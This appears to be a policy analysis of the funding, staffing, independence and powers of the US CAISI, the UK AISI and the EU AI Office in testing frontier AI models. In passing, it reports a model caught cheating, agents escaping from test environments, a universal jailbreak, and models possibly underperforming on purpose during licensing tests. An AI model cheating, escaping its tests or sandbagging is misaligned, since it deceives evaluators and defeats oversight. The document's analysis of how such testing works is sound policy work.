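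Few people have more than two of these skills, so a unit below a certain size can't run a whole examination by itself.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests 34 new posts to expand CAISI's work. Fourteen are for AI research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists, and only two are for senior specialists in offensive cyber. The rest include computer scientists, data scientists, IT specialists and support staff. None of the job titles mentions biology, although testing for chemical and biological threats is one of the request's stated purposes. CAISI presumably expects its existing Chem/Bio team and experts from other agencies to do that work.

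### What the two units have to spend

CAISI received $10 million in regular funding in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research that year, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, according to the instructions quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*.

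For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration has asked to increase CAISI's funding from a base of $11 million to $27 million, according to NIST's submission. AI is the only NIST programme for which it requested an increase, and the agency's overall budget would fall by more than half.

Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) puts CAISI's planned total at $28 million, apparently by assigning CAISI the whole $17 million increase for NIST's AI work. Almost $1 million of that increase is an adjustment to the wider AI programme, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), so $27 million is the better figure. This is only a request, and in November 2026 an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still gave CAISI's allocation as $10 million a year.

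Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million. It combines the $10 million from Congress with half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, announced the award in July 2024 in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*. But NIST's accounts show a transfer of $4.3 million from that agency for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 and none in fiscal 2026. The accounts don't name CAISI as the recipient, though the source and purpose are consistent with the award.

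CAISI could still have spent $15 million in 2026 by using money left over from the year before. NIST's whole AI programme spent about $13 million less than its appropriation in 2025 and expected to spend $14 million more than its appropriation in 2026. Transformer's figure is therefore plausible for one year's spending but too high for regular income. A member of Congress quoted in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* called the award a "one-time grant" and wanted consistent appropriations instead.

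| Fiscal year | Money for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $27 million | Requested by the administration |
| 2026 | $10 million, or $11 million in NIST's base | Appropriated |
| 2025 | $10 million, probably plus a $4.3 million transfer | Appropriated, with one-off money |
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |

Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which implies that AISI's budget is a little under $90 million. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million. These figures for AISI are roughly the same, and the ratios differ mainly because Transformer's includes CAISI's one-off money. Without that money, AISI has between seven and nine times CAISI's funding, so "almost six times" understates the gap in regular funding.

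If Congress granted the full request, the gap would narrow to the point where AISI had only about three times CAISI's budget. But in October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, more than a year's budget on either estimate, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period for the spending. Over four years, it would add £30 million a year.

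The difference in resources may already affect what each unit finds. Transformer reports that the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is what we would expect if AISI, the larger unit, searched more thoroughly. However, the developers write these documents, and CAISI may have reported findings to them that they did not publish.

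### How many people work there

Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. This is harder to check because NIST's budget lists 93 posts for all its AI work in fiscal 2026 and gives no separate figure for CAISI.

The budget allows a rough estimate of CAISI's current staff. The 34 new posts would provide the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year and cost $5.1 million in pay and benefits, or about $203,000 per full-time equivalent. At that rate, CAISI could employ about 54 people if it spent its whole $11 million base on staff, or about 17 if it spent slightly under a third, the share in the requested increase. The actual number is probably between 17 and 54, so 34 more posts would be a major expansion.

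If Transformer's ratio is right, AISI has at least 50 staff and possibly more than 160. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body, which supports Transformer's claim that AISI is larger, but not the specific ratio.

### Why hiring is difficult

Of CAISI's 34 proposed posts, 31 would pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that experts in testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", or limited periods in government. A limited term makes a lower salary easier to accept, but the unit then loses people soon after they have learned how its tests work.

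Employment rules further limit who CAISI can hire. NIST requires CAISI's employees to be US citizens, which excludes foreign researchers however long they have worked in America. Most of the work is also in person, in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office should help, because people at nearby AI companies can join CAISI without moving house.

Britain has similar problems. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* mentions frustration with rigid promotion structures and slow, restrictive security clearance. Experts who have not lived in the UK for long may be unable to share what they know in classified settings. AISI can employ them on public research, but that doesn't help much with tests that concern a secret weapons programme.

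Clearance also delays eligible people. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance by September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. A testing unit that gets more money after an alarming result may therefore wait months for more testers.

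CAISI's more basic problem is that none of its six teams is hiring, according to NIST's careers page, which was updated on 30 September 2026 and unchanged in mid-November. Private salaries can't explain this, because CAISI has no vacancies even for people who would accept its pay. The page gives no reason, but a lack of money is a likely one, since the new posts depend on Congress.

The US government can hire technical staff when it makes this a priority. After losing about a third of its workforce, CISA waived its usual hiring limits and added more than 200 people. A separate programme, the US Tech Force, hired nearly 500 engineers from the private sector. Few of these recruits are likely to know how to test a frontier model, but there are far more of them than CAISI has asked for.

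Political interference may also deter people from this work. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as CAISI's head. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and since then the director of NIST has also been acting head of CAISI. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They may continue to work on testing, but their departure would be a serious loss for a unit that probably has only a few dozen staff.

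Still, both units have attracted people who could earn more elsewhere. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety as of July 2026, used to lead work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A government can offer early access to many companies' models and a chance to influence policy, which some researchers evidently value more than the extra pay. The offer is less attractive if the job might end within days.

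### Test-making costs more than test-running

At the median price of $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. The slowest run took nearly 59 hours, which would cost about $640 at the same hourly price. Even if each of the six slowest runs had cost that much, the total would have been under $5,000. GPT-6 Astra's 11 completed runs would add about $4,700 at their median price.

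The range took five months to design, build and secure. One specialist on the lower of CAISI's two proposed salaries would earn about $60,000 in that time, or 30 times the estimated cost of the 12 runs. British and American pay differ, but not by a factor of 30. AISI also used contractors from SpecterOps and had help from the NCSC, so the full labour cost was presumably much higher. People who can build tests of this kind are much scarcer than the computing power needed to run them.

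Labour is also a recurring cost, since ranges can become too easy within months and need replacing. Extra money can do little to speed up the next one at short notice, because new staff need time to get clearance and learn the job.

Evaluation units also need staff to review the runs afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and nobody could read 12 runs of that size in full, even if much of the total was the same text processed again. Software can flag suspicious passages, but a person has to decide whether the model broke a rule, misunderstood its instructions or found a fault in the test.

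### When computing becomes expensive

The comparison with Zero Energy leaves out larger experiments. At that test's rate of about $2.30 per million tokens, a run that used a billion tokens would cost about $2,300. Ten such runs on each of 100 tasks would cost $2.3 million, a fifth of CAISI's base budget. AISI has found that models keep improving at cyber tasks as their token budgets double, so a unit trying to find the limit of a model's ability could spend almost any amount.

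A unit could save money by testing most models on a modest budget and spending heavily only on the few that come close to a threshold. This would miss a model whose ability appears only after a long run, so the unit would also need to test a few other models on a large budget as a check.

Secure hardware is another expense. A unit that tests a closed model through the developer's service buys tokens and needs no specialised chips of its own. If it runs an open-weight model on its own servers, or any model on a classified network, it has to buy or rent those chips and pay for a protected place to keep them. NIST's requested increase for CAISI includes $1.8 million for equipment and $1.9 million for communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges, which together equal almost three-quarters of the cost of the new staff. The budget doesn't show how much of this is for running models.

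Trials with human volunteers are also expensive. The laboratory trial with beginners cost $1.9 million, about 17% of CAISI's base budget, so CAISI could hardly afford two a year, even if it had the specialists.

AISI has enough money for many test runs and is limited mainly by how fast skilled people can build tests and interpret the results. CAISI needs people with the same skills but can't recruit them while its teams are closed to applicants, so its immediate problem is money or permission to hire.

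NIST's targets are for CAISI to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the funding increase and four without it, and 12 and five by 2029. The number of published reports is an imperfect measure of CAISI's work, because the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June and because a quick set of automated questions counts the same as a new cyber range.

### Smaller institutes and the international network

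If the British government's claim about AISI's testing team is right, every other country has fewer testers. The EU AI Office's total headcount would overstate how many people can examine a model, because its staff also write guidance and enforce the EU's AI Act. The office's legal power to demand access to models is of little use without staff who can test them.

Several governments placed their institutes inside organisations that already had researchers. Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, South Korea in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, and Singapore in a centre at Nanyang Technological University. India chose a network of universities and other partners. Canada announced C$50 million over five years when it launched its institute in 2024. That averages C$10 million a year, somewhat less than the US CAISI's appropriation.

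A host organisation can provide offices, computers and experienced scientists from the start. It is less likely to have people who have trained a frontier model or attacked a well-defended network. A small institute would also struggle to keep a team employed to build simulated networks for cyberattack tests. Its time is probably better spent on tests that larger units neglect, such as whether a model's safeguards work in Korean or Hindi, or how a model performs in its own country's public services.

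For other tests, the institutes can share work. They have an International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and in February 2026 AISI published the network's account of areas of agreement and open questions in AI evaluation. Agreeing on methods can save time, because if Canada's institute trusts how AISI ran a cyber test, it doesn't have to spend five months building its own. In May 2026 AISI signed an agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings and work on good practice.

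AISI and CAISI have tested models together, including the Chinese model Kimi K3. Joint testing is easiest with open-weight models like this one, because neither unit needs the developer's permission. With a closed model, the developer may have agreed to give access to only one of them. A unit that uses classified knowledge to write its best questions may also be unable to show them even to an allied government.

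Sharing software avoids most of these difficulties. AISI gives away Inspect, a toolkit for building and running evaluations, and says it began releasing other parts of its research software in June 2026. An institute with five engineers can use Inspect to connect a model to its tools, run the tasks and record the results, and spend its time on the questions. Common software also makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test. But an undetected fault in the software could affect several countries' results in the same way, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence that the results are correct.

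### Contractors and borrowed experts

CAISI plans to buy outside help as well as hire staff. The requested increase includes $3 million for research and development contracts and $2.1 million for other services from outside the government. Together, that $5.1 million is almost exactly what NIST would spend on the new staff's pay and benefits. Contractors don't have to follow federal pay scales, and a unit can bring in a rare specialist for two months without having a full year of work for them.

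SpecterOps can host many copies of a range at once, so a unit doesn't have to maintain hundreds of simulated machines itself. The unit still needs employees who can judge the contractor's work. AISI missed the misconfigured router in its own checks of Zero Energy, and a unit with fewer security engineers would probably miss more.

Contractors may also work for the companies whose models are being tested. Irregular has tested models for OpenAI and done research alongside AISI, and developers are obvious customers for SpecterOps' ranges. Without intending to leak anything, a contractor could reuse part of a government test in a range that a developer then used for training. The developer's next model might then do well on the test because it had been trained on similar material.

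The secret chemistry benchmark DualChem raises a similar concern. Its maker, Scale AI, also sells training data to AI developers, and Meta, which builds its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. There is no evidence that Meta has seen the questions, but CAISI would still be wise to find out who at Scale can read them and to keep a second set that only government staff have seen. If a model scored much higher on the first set than on the second, that would suggest the first had leaked.

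Experts from elsewhere in government don't have these commercial interests. CAISI can call on national security specialists through its TRAINS Taskforce, and the NCSC helps AISI with its ranges. In September 2025 AISI appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Borrowed experts bring security clearances and classified knowledge that new recruits would lack. But in a crisis, when a testing unit is most likely to need them, their own agencies will want them back.

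### Developers as suppliers and employers

Testing units already depend on developers for access to closed models and could come to depend on them for computing too. The British government's October 2026 package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in model credits.

The lab is separate from AISI and will not examine the two companies' models, so this is not a direct conflict of interest. The credits probably also cost the companies less than £200 million to provide, because that figure is presumably their value at customer prices. But a lab that built its work around free use of two companies' models would find it expensive to switch, and ministers might hesitate to publish a harsh finding about a company supporting another of their projects. AISI can afford to avoid such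 obligations for most tests. Runs on Zero Energy cost so little that it could pay the developer full price.

ABC News reports that OpenAI has also urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The company may want competent testing, or it may prefer a friendly voluntary examiner to a regulator with legal powers. Its motive matters less if Congress provides the money, because OpenAI can't withdraw that money after a bad result.

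Staff who move between developers and testing units are a harder problem. A tester who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason not to offend it, and one who leaves for a developer takes knowledge of the secret tests along. "Tours of duty" would make such moves routine. But people who have worked inside a frontier company know how its models are trained and where to look for weaknesses, which few people learn anywhere else. A ban on hiring them would make the unit more independent but worse at testing.

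Burns's removal shows that a past employer can also count against a candidate for political reasons. If each administration distrusts people from a different company, CAISI will have even fewer candidates.

The usual remedies for conflicts of interest are to make staff sell their shares in AI companies, keep them off tests of a recent employer's models, and make them wait before taking a job with a company they have examined. Each of these has a drawback when the unit is small. A long wait will put off people who only want to serve for two years. And if CAISI has only a few specialists in offensive cyber, keeping one of them off tests of OpenAI's models could remove a large part of the team from the test where it is most needed.

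## Who sees the results and what they can change

The developer is usually the first party outside the testing unit to learn the results. Security agencies and ministers may learn them next, and the public last, if at all. AISI and CAISI can't block a release themselves, so the effect of their findings depends on who receives them. A developer can change the model, a security agency can warn likely victims, and ministers can put pressure on a company or use powers that the testers lack.

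### Who hears first

Only the developer can fix a closed model, so it makes sense to tell the developer first and keep a new jailbreak from attackers in the meantime. But this gives the developer some control over what everyone else learns. Outsiders often learn of AISI's results from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model. If AISI had found five vulnerabilities and the card listed three, readers would have no reason to suspect there were two more.

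In Britain, the NCSC is often among the next to learn of the results, and it issued advice to organisations after the Zero Energy results. AISI's work also appears to feed into regulation elsewhere in government, according to Transformer. This gives AISI indirect influence on companies it has no power over. For example, a financial regulator could ask banks to prepare for a kind of attack that AISI had seen a model carry out.

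CAISI has less influence within its own government. In June 2026 the White House published a national security memo whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The White House has also been taking closer control of the unit. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters.

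In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think closer ties could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had changed a finding unless CAISI also published the original.

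### The halt to CAISI's public reports

About a week after President Trump signed the June order, administration officials, including Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Unnamed people quoted by Hindustan Times said the halt would last while agencies implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing models and working with other agencies.

The dispute was partly about who would control testing. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to play a bigger role in evaluating models. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI argued that CAISI should keep its power. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

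The stated reason for the halt became much weaker in August, when the White House declared the order's framework complete. Congress began asking that month why reporting had stopped, but the reports still had not resumed in November, according to the Associated Press.

The halt is only partial. In July CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, Kimi K3. The public still gets some findings about Chinese models, with American models as a comparison, but apparently no new reports devoted to American models. A general need for secrecy doesn't explain this pattern well. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so a report on its hacking capabilities should be at least as useful to them as one on a closed American model.

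### Secrecy and publication

Governments have good security reasons to keep some results secret. Criminals could learn from a detailed report which model to use for a particular attack and how to get past its safeguards. Test questions based on intelligence could reveal what a government knows about a weapons programme. Developers may also share unreleased models more willingly if they know rivals won't read about the faults.

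But publishing results lets people outside government act on them. A hospital can't prepare for a new kind of attack if the warning is classified. Researchers can also check published results. Because AISI disclosed the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, readers could see that the result did not cover breaking in from outside. The Associated Press quoted Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, as saying that decisions of such public consequence should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

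Security justifies withholding a working jailbreak, the route of an attack or the questions in a biological test. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the overall result, the version of the model tested, the number of runs or the time available. AISI published most of these details for Zero Energy. It still chooses which results to release, so they may not be typical of what it finds, but readers can at least judge them.

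Delaying publication can also reduce the conflict. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give the company about 90 days to repair it before they publish. A testing unit could do the same when it finds flaws in a closed model's safeguards. This would work less well for an open-weight model, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

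### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The office begins with a request for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the information is insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the Act. It can appoint independent experts to help, and it can request access to the model through its interface, or to its source code.

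Article 93 then allows the Commission to ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission has started to mention the most drastic of these powers in public. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

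So far the Commission is known to have used only the first step. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. One set of questions covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* without naming the recipients.

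In October Virkkunen told dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about the agents that had escaped from tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were responsible and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

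Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls these requests an investigation. That seems premature, because Virkkunen was still saying in November that the Commission could open one later. As of October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

It is also unclear how much the Commission can do before a model's release. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Hardwareluxx points out that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

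A Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some legal experts disagree, and Punto Informatico expects the Commission's broad reading to lead to legal disputes. The exception for real-world tests gives the Commission some support, but nobody intended the tests the agents escaped from to take place in the real world, and a court might decide that the exception covers only planned trials. The Commission would have a much easier case if the agents ran on a model already on sale in Europe.

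The Commission may be less able to test an unreleased model than AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release even though it had no power to require the test.

| Body | Can it demand a model? | Can it restrict a model? | Does it publish test results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | No | A selection |
| CAISI | No | No | Some on Chinese models, apparently none devoted to American models since June 2026 |
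| NSA, under the June order | No | No | The benchmark is classified |
| US Commerce Department | Not under the June order | Yes, abroad, through export controls | Only through CAISI and NIST |
| European Commission | Yes, at least once the model is on the EU market | Yes | None so far |

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The US government has restricted models without any licensing law. According to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Commerce Department cited national security in June 2026 when it made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced models. The June executive order did not prevent this. Its provisions may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, as the National Law Review explains. The executive order does not remove the government's powers under other laws, such as export controls.

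CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. It describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle between people with access to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. By late July AISI was testing Mythos 5, so at least one foreign body had access to it.

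This account describes private discussions, so a test result may have influenced a participant without any reporter hearing of it. A result mattered only if a different one would have changed the decision. The Commerce Department had published no threshold for Mythos or Fable, so outsiders can't tell what score would have led to a more favorable decision.

The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, and CAISI again played only a minor role. AISI found vulnerabilities in the model and METR caught it cheating, but there is no public evidence that either finding caused the delay or that OpenAI had to fix anything to get approval. OpenAI waited even though no law required it to get permission, which suggests that it did not feel free to ignore the government.

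Lobbying also affected the June order. According to Lennett, Trump was about to sign a nearly identical draft in late May but cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks reportedly campaigned against it overnight.

CAISI's unfavourable findings about DeepSeek's security have not led to a ban on Chinese models. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have stopped Americans from using their software without a licence. SAN reports that officials who feared such measures would stifle innovation won the argument. They did not necessarily disagree with CAISI, since an insecure model can still be useful to an American start-up that wants a cheap one.

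Test results have had a clearer effect on developers. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI found a universal jailbreak, but AISI could not verify the final version, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much protection the update added. OpenAI and Anthropic have also listed AISI findings in system cards. Such a listing is evidence that the developer accepted the finding, but not that it fixed the problem.

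A jailbreak may be easier to act on than a dangerous capability because it is a specific fault, which engineers can often reduce without delaying a release for long. If testers find that a model is extremely good at hacking, the developer has to decide whether to sell it and to whom, and the government has to decide whether to interfere.

### Plans in Washington and London

Two proposals in Congress would give CAISI a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its current duties into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. The House Science Committee considered the bill in late June 2026.

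The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would then license private organisations to audit models. By July nobody had introduced the bill in Congress, and its chances had all but ended because most Democrats found its provision overriding state AI laws too broad. Transformer reports that the sponsors were trying to pass parts of the bill separately. Neither proposal appears to have become law since, and any bill this Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

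In October Trump created the administration's own review body, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and Wiles. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It has 120 days to make recommendations on matters including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. If that period began with the announcement, the recommendations are due in early February 2027.

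In October 2026, British ministers promised AISI more money, but AISI wrote that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Voluntary testing works best when the developer wants to know the results. A company that expects no penalty has less reason to withhold a version of its model without safeguards or to stop its engineers from talking frankly to the testers. A government can also start voluntary testing before anyone agrees on what score is dangerous, as Britain and America both did. AISI has probably learned more about unreleased models through voluntary testing than the Commission has with its legal powers.

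However, any company can refuse to take part, including one with something to hide. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called its voluntary nature a fiction, according to Lennett. Both could be right, since a company that wants nothing from the government can ignore a request, while one that fears export controls may feel it has no choice. The pressure on a developer then depends more on its relations with the administration than on how dangerous its model is.

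A law could make testing compulsory but let developers decide whether to release their models. Every frontier model would then face the same tests, and a flawed test could not keep a useful product off the market. If the results were public, customers and insurers could act on them. The draft Great American AI Act would similarly require developers to have a licensed private auditor but allow them to ignore the auditor's recommendations.

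As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. It does not require them to submit the model to an outside test.

The main objection to compulsory testing without a veto is that a government could discover a serious danger and be unable to stop the release. A legal duty might also make developers less helpful, since they may hand over only what the law requires. The law would therefore have to state which version the testers get, whether its safeguards are off and how long they have to test it. Those details would need frequent revision as models changed.

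### A licence with a pass mark

Under a licensing system, a regulator could stop a release even if the developer wanted to go ahead. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Virkkunen expressed the basic idea when she told dpa that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A published pass mark would also be fairer to developers than the process that led to the controls on Mythos and Fable, because they would know the rule before building the model.

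Present tests can't support a reliable pass mark. Suppose a regulator licenses any model that fails all ten attempts at a dangerous task. A model with a true success rate of 10% would still have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of getting a licence. Requiring 30 failed attempts would cut that chance to about 4%, but extra attempts don't help if the testers used a poor scaffold or the model underperformed on purpose.

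A pass mark would also give developers a financial reason to want low scores on dangerous tasks. They could lower the scores by making the model safer or by giving the testers less help in drawing out its full ability, and the testers might not be able to tell which had happened.

Refusing a licence might also bring only a short delay, because the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in cyber skills. If foreign developers kept publishing their weights, similar skills could soon be available. The delay might still be useful if banks and hospitals used it to fix their systems.

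### Accredited private auditors

Private auditors could add testers faster than a government that struggles to hire them. The six companies that agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. But each company hires its own auditor, and the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

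A developer that can choose which auditor's report to show has a better chance of presenting a clean one, even when every auditor is honest. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a serious problem and each of five auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing it. With one randomly assigned auditor, the developer has a 20% chance of a clean report. If it could commission all five and show only the best result, the chance would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

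The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, help pay for them through industry fees and assign them to audits. The paper compares this to the system for company accounts, in which auditors answer to an independent board under government oversight. The plan is stricter about who picks the auditor, since a company normally chooses the firm that audits its accounts.

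The fees would be optional, so a developer that disliked the system might stay out of it. Congress could make participation compulsory, but the auditors would still need enough access to find anything.

A harder problem is that the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body. The federation argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so private auditors should do the technical work under federal oversight. The same concern applies to the clearinghouse. An administration that could pressure CAISI could also pressure the officials who accredit auditors and assign them to models. Fee income would partly protect the clearinghouse from budget cuts, but it wouldn't protect it from a president who could dismiss the people in charge.
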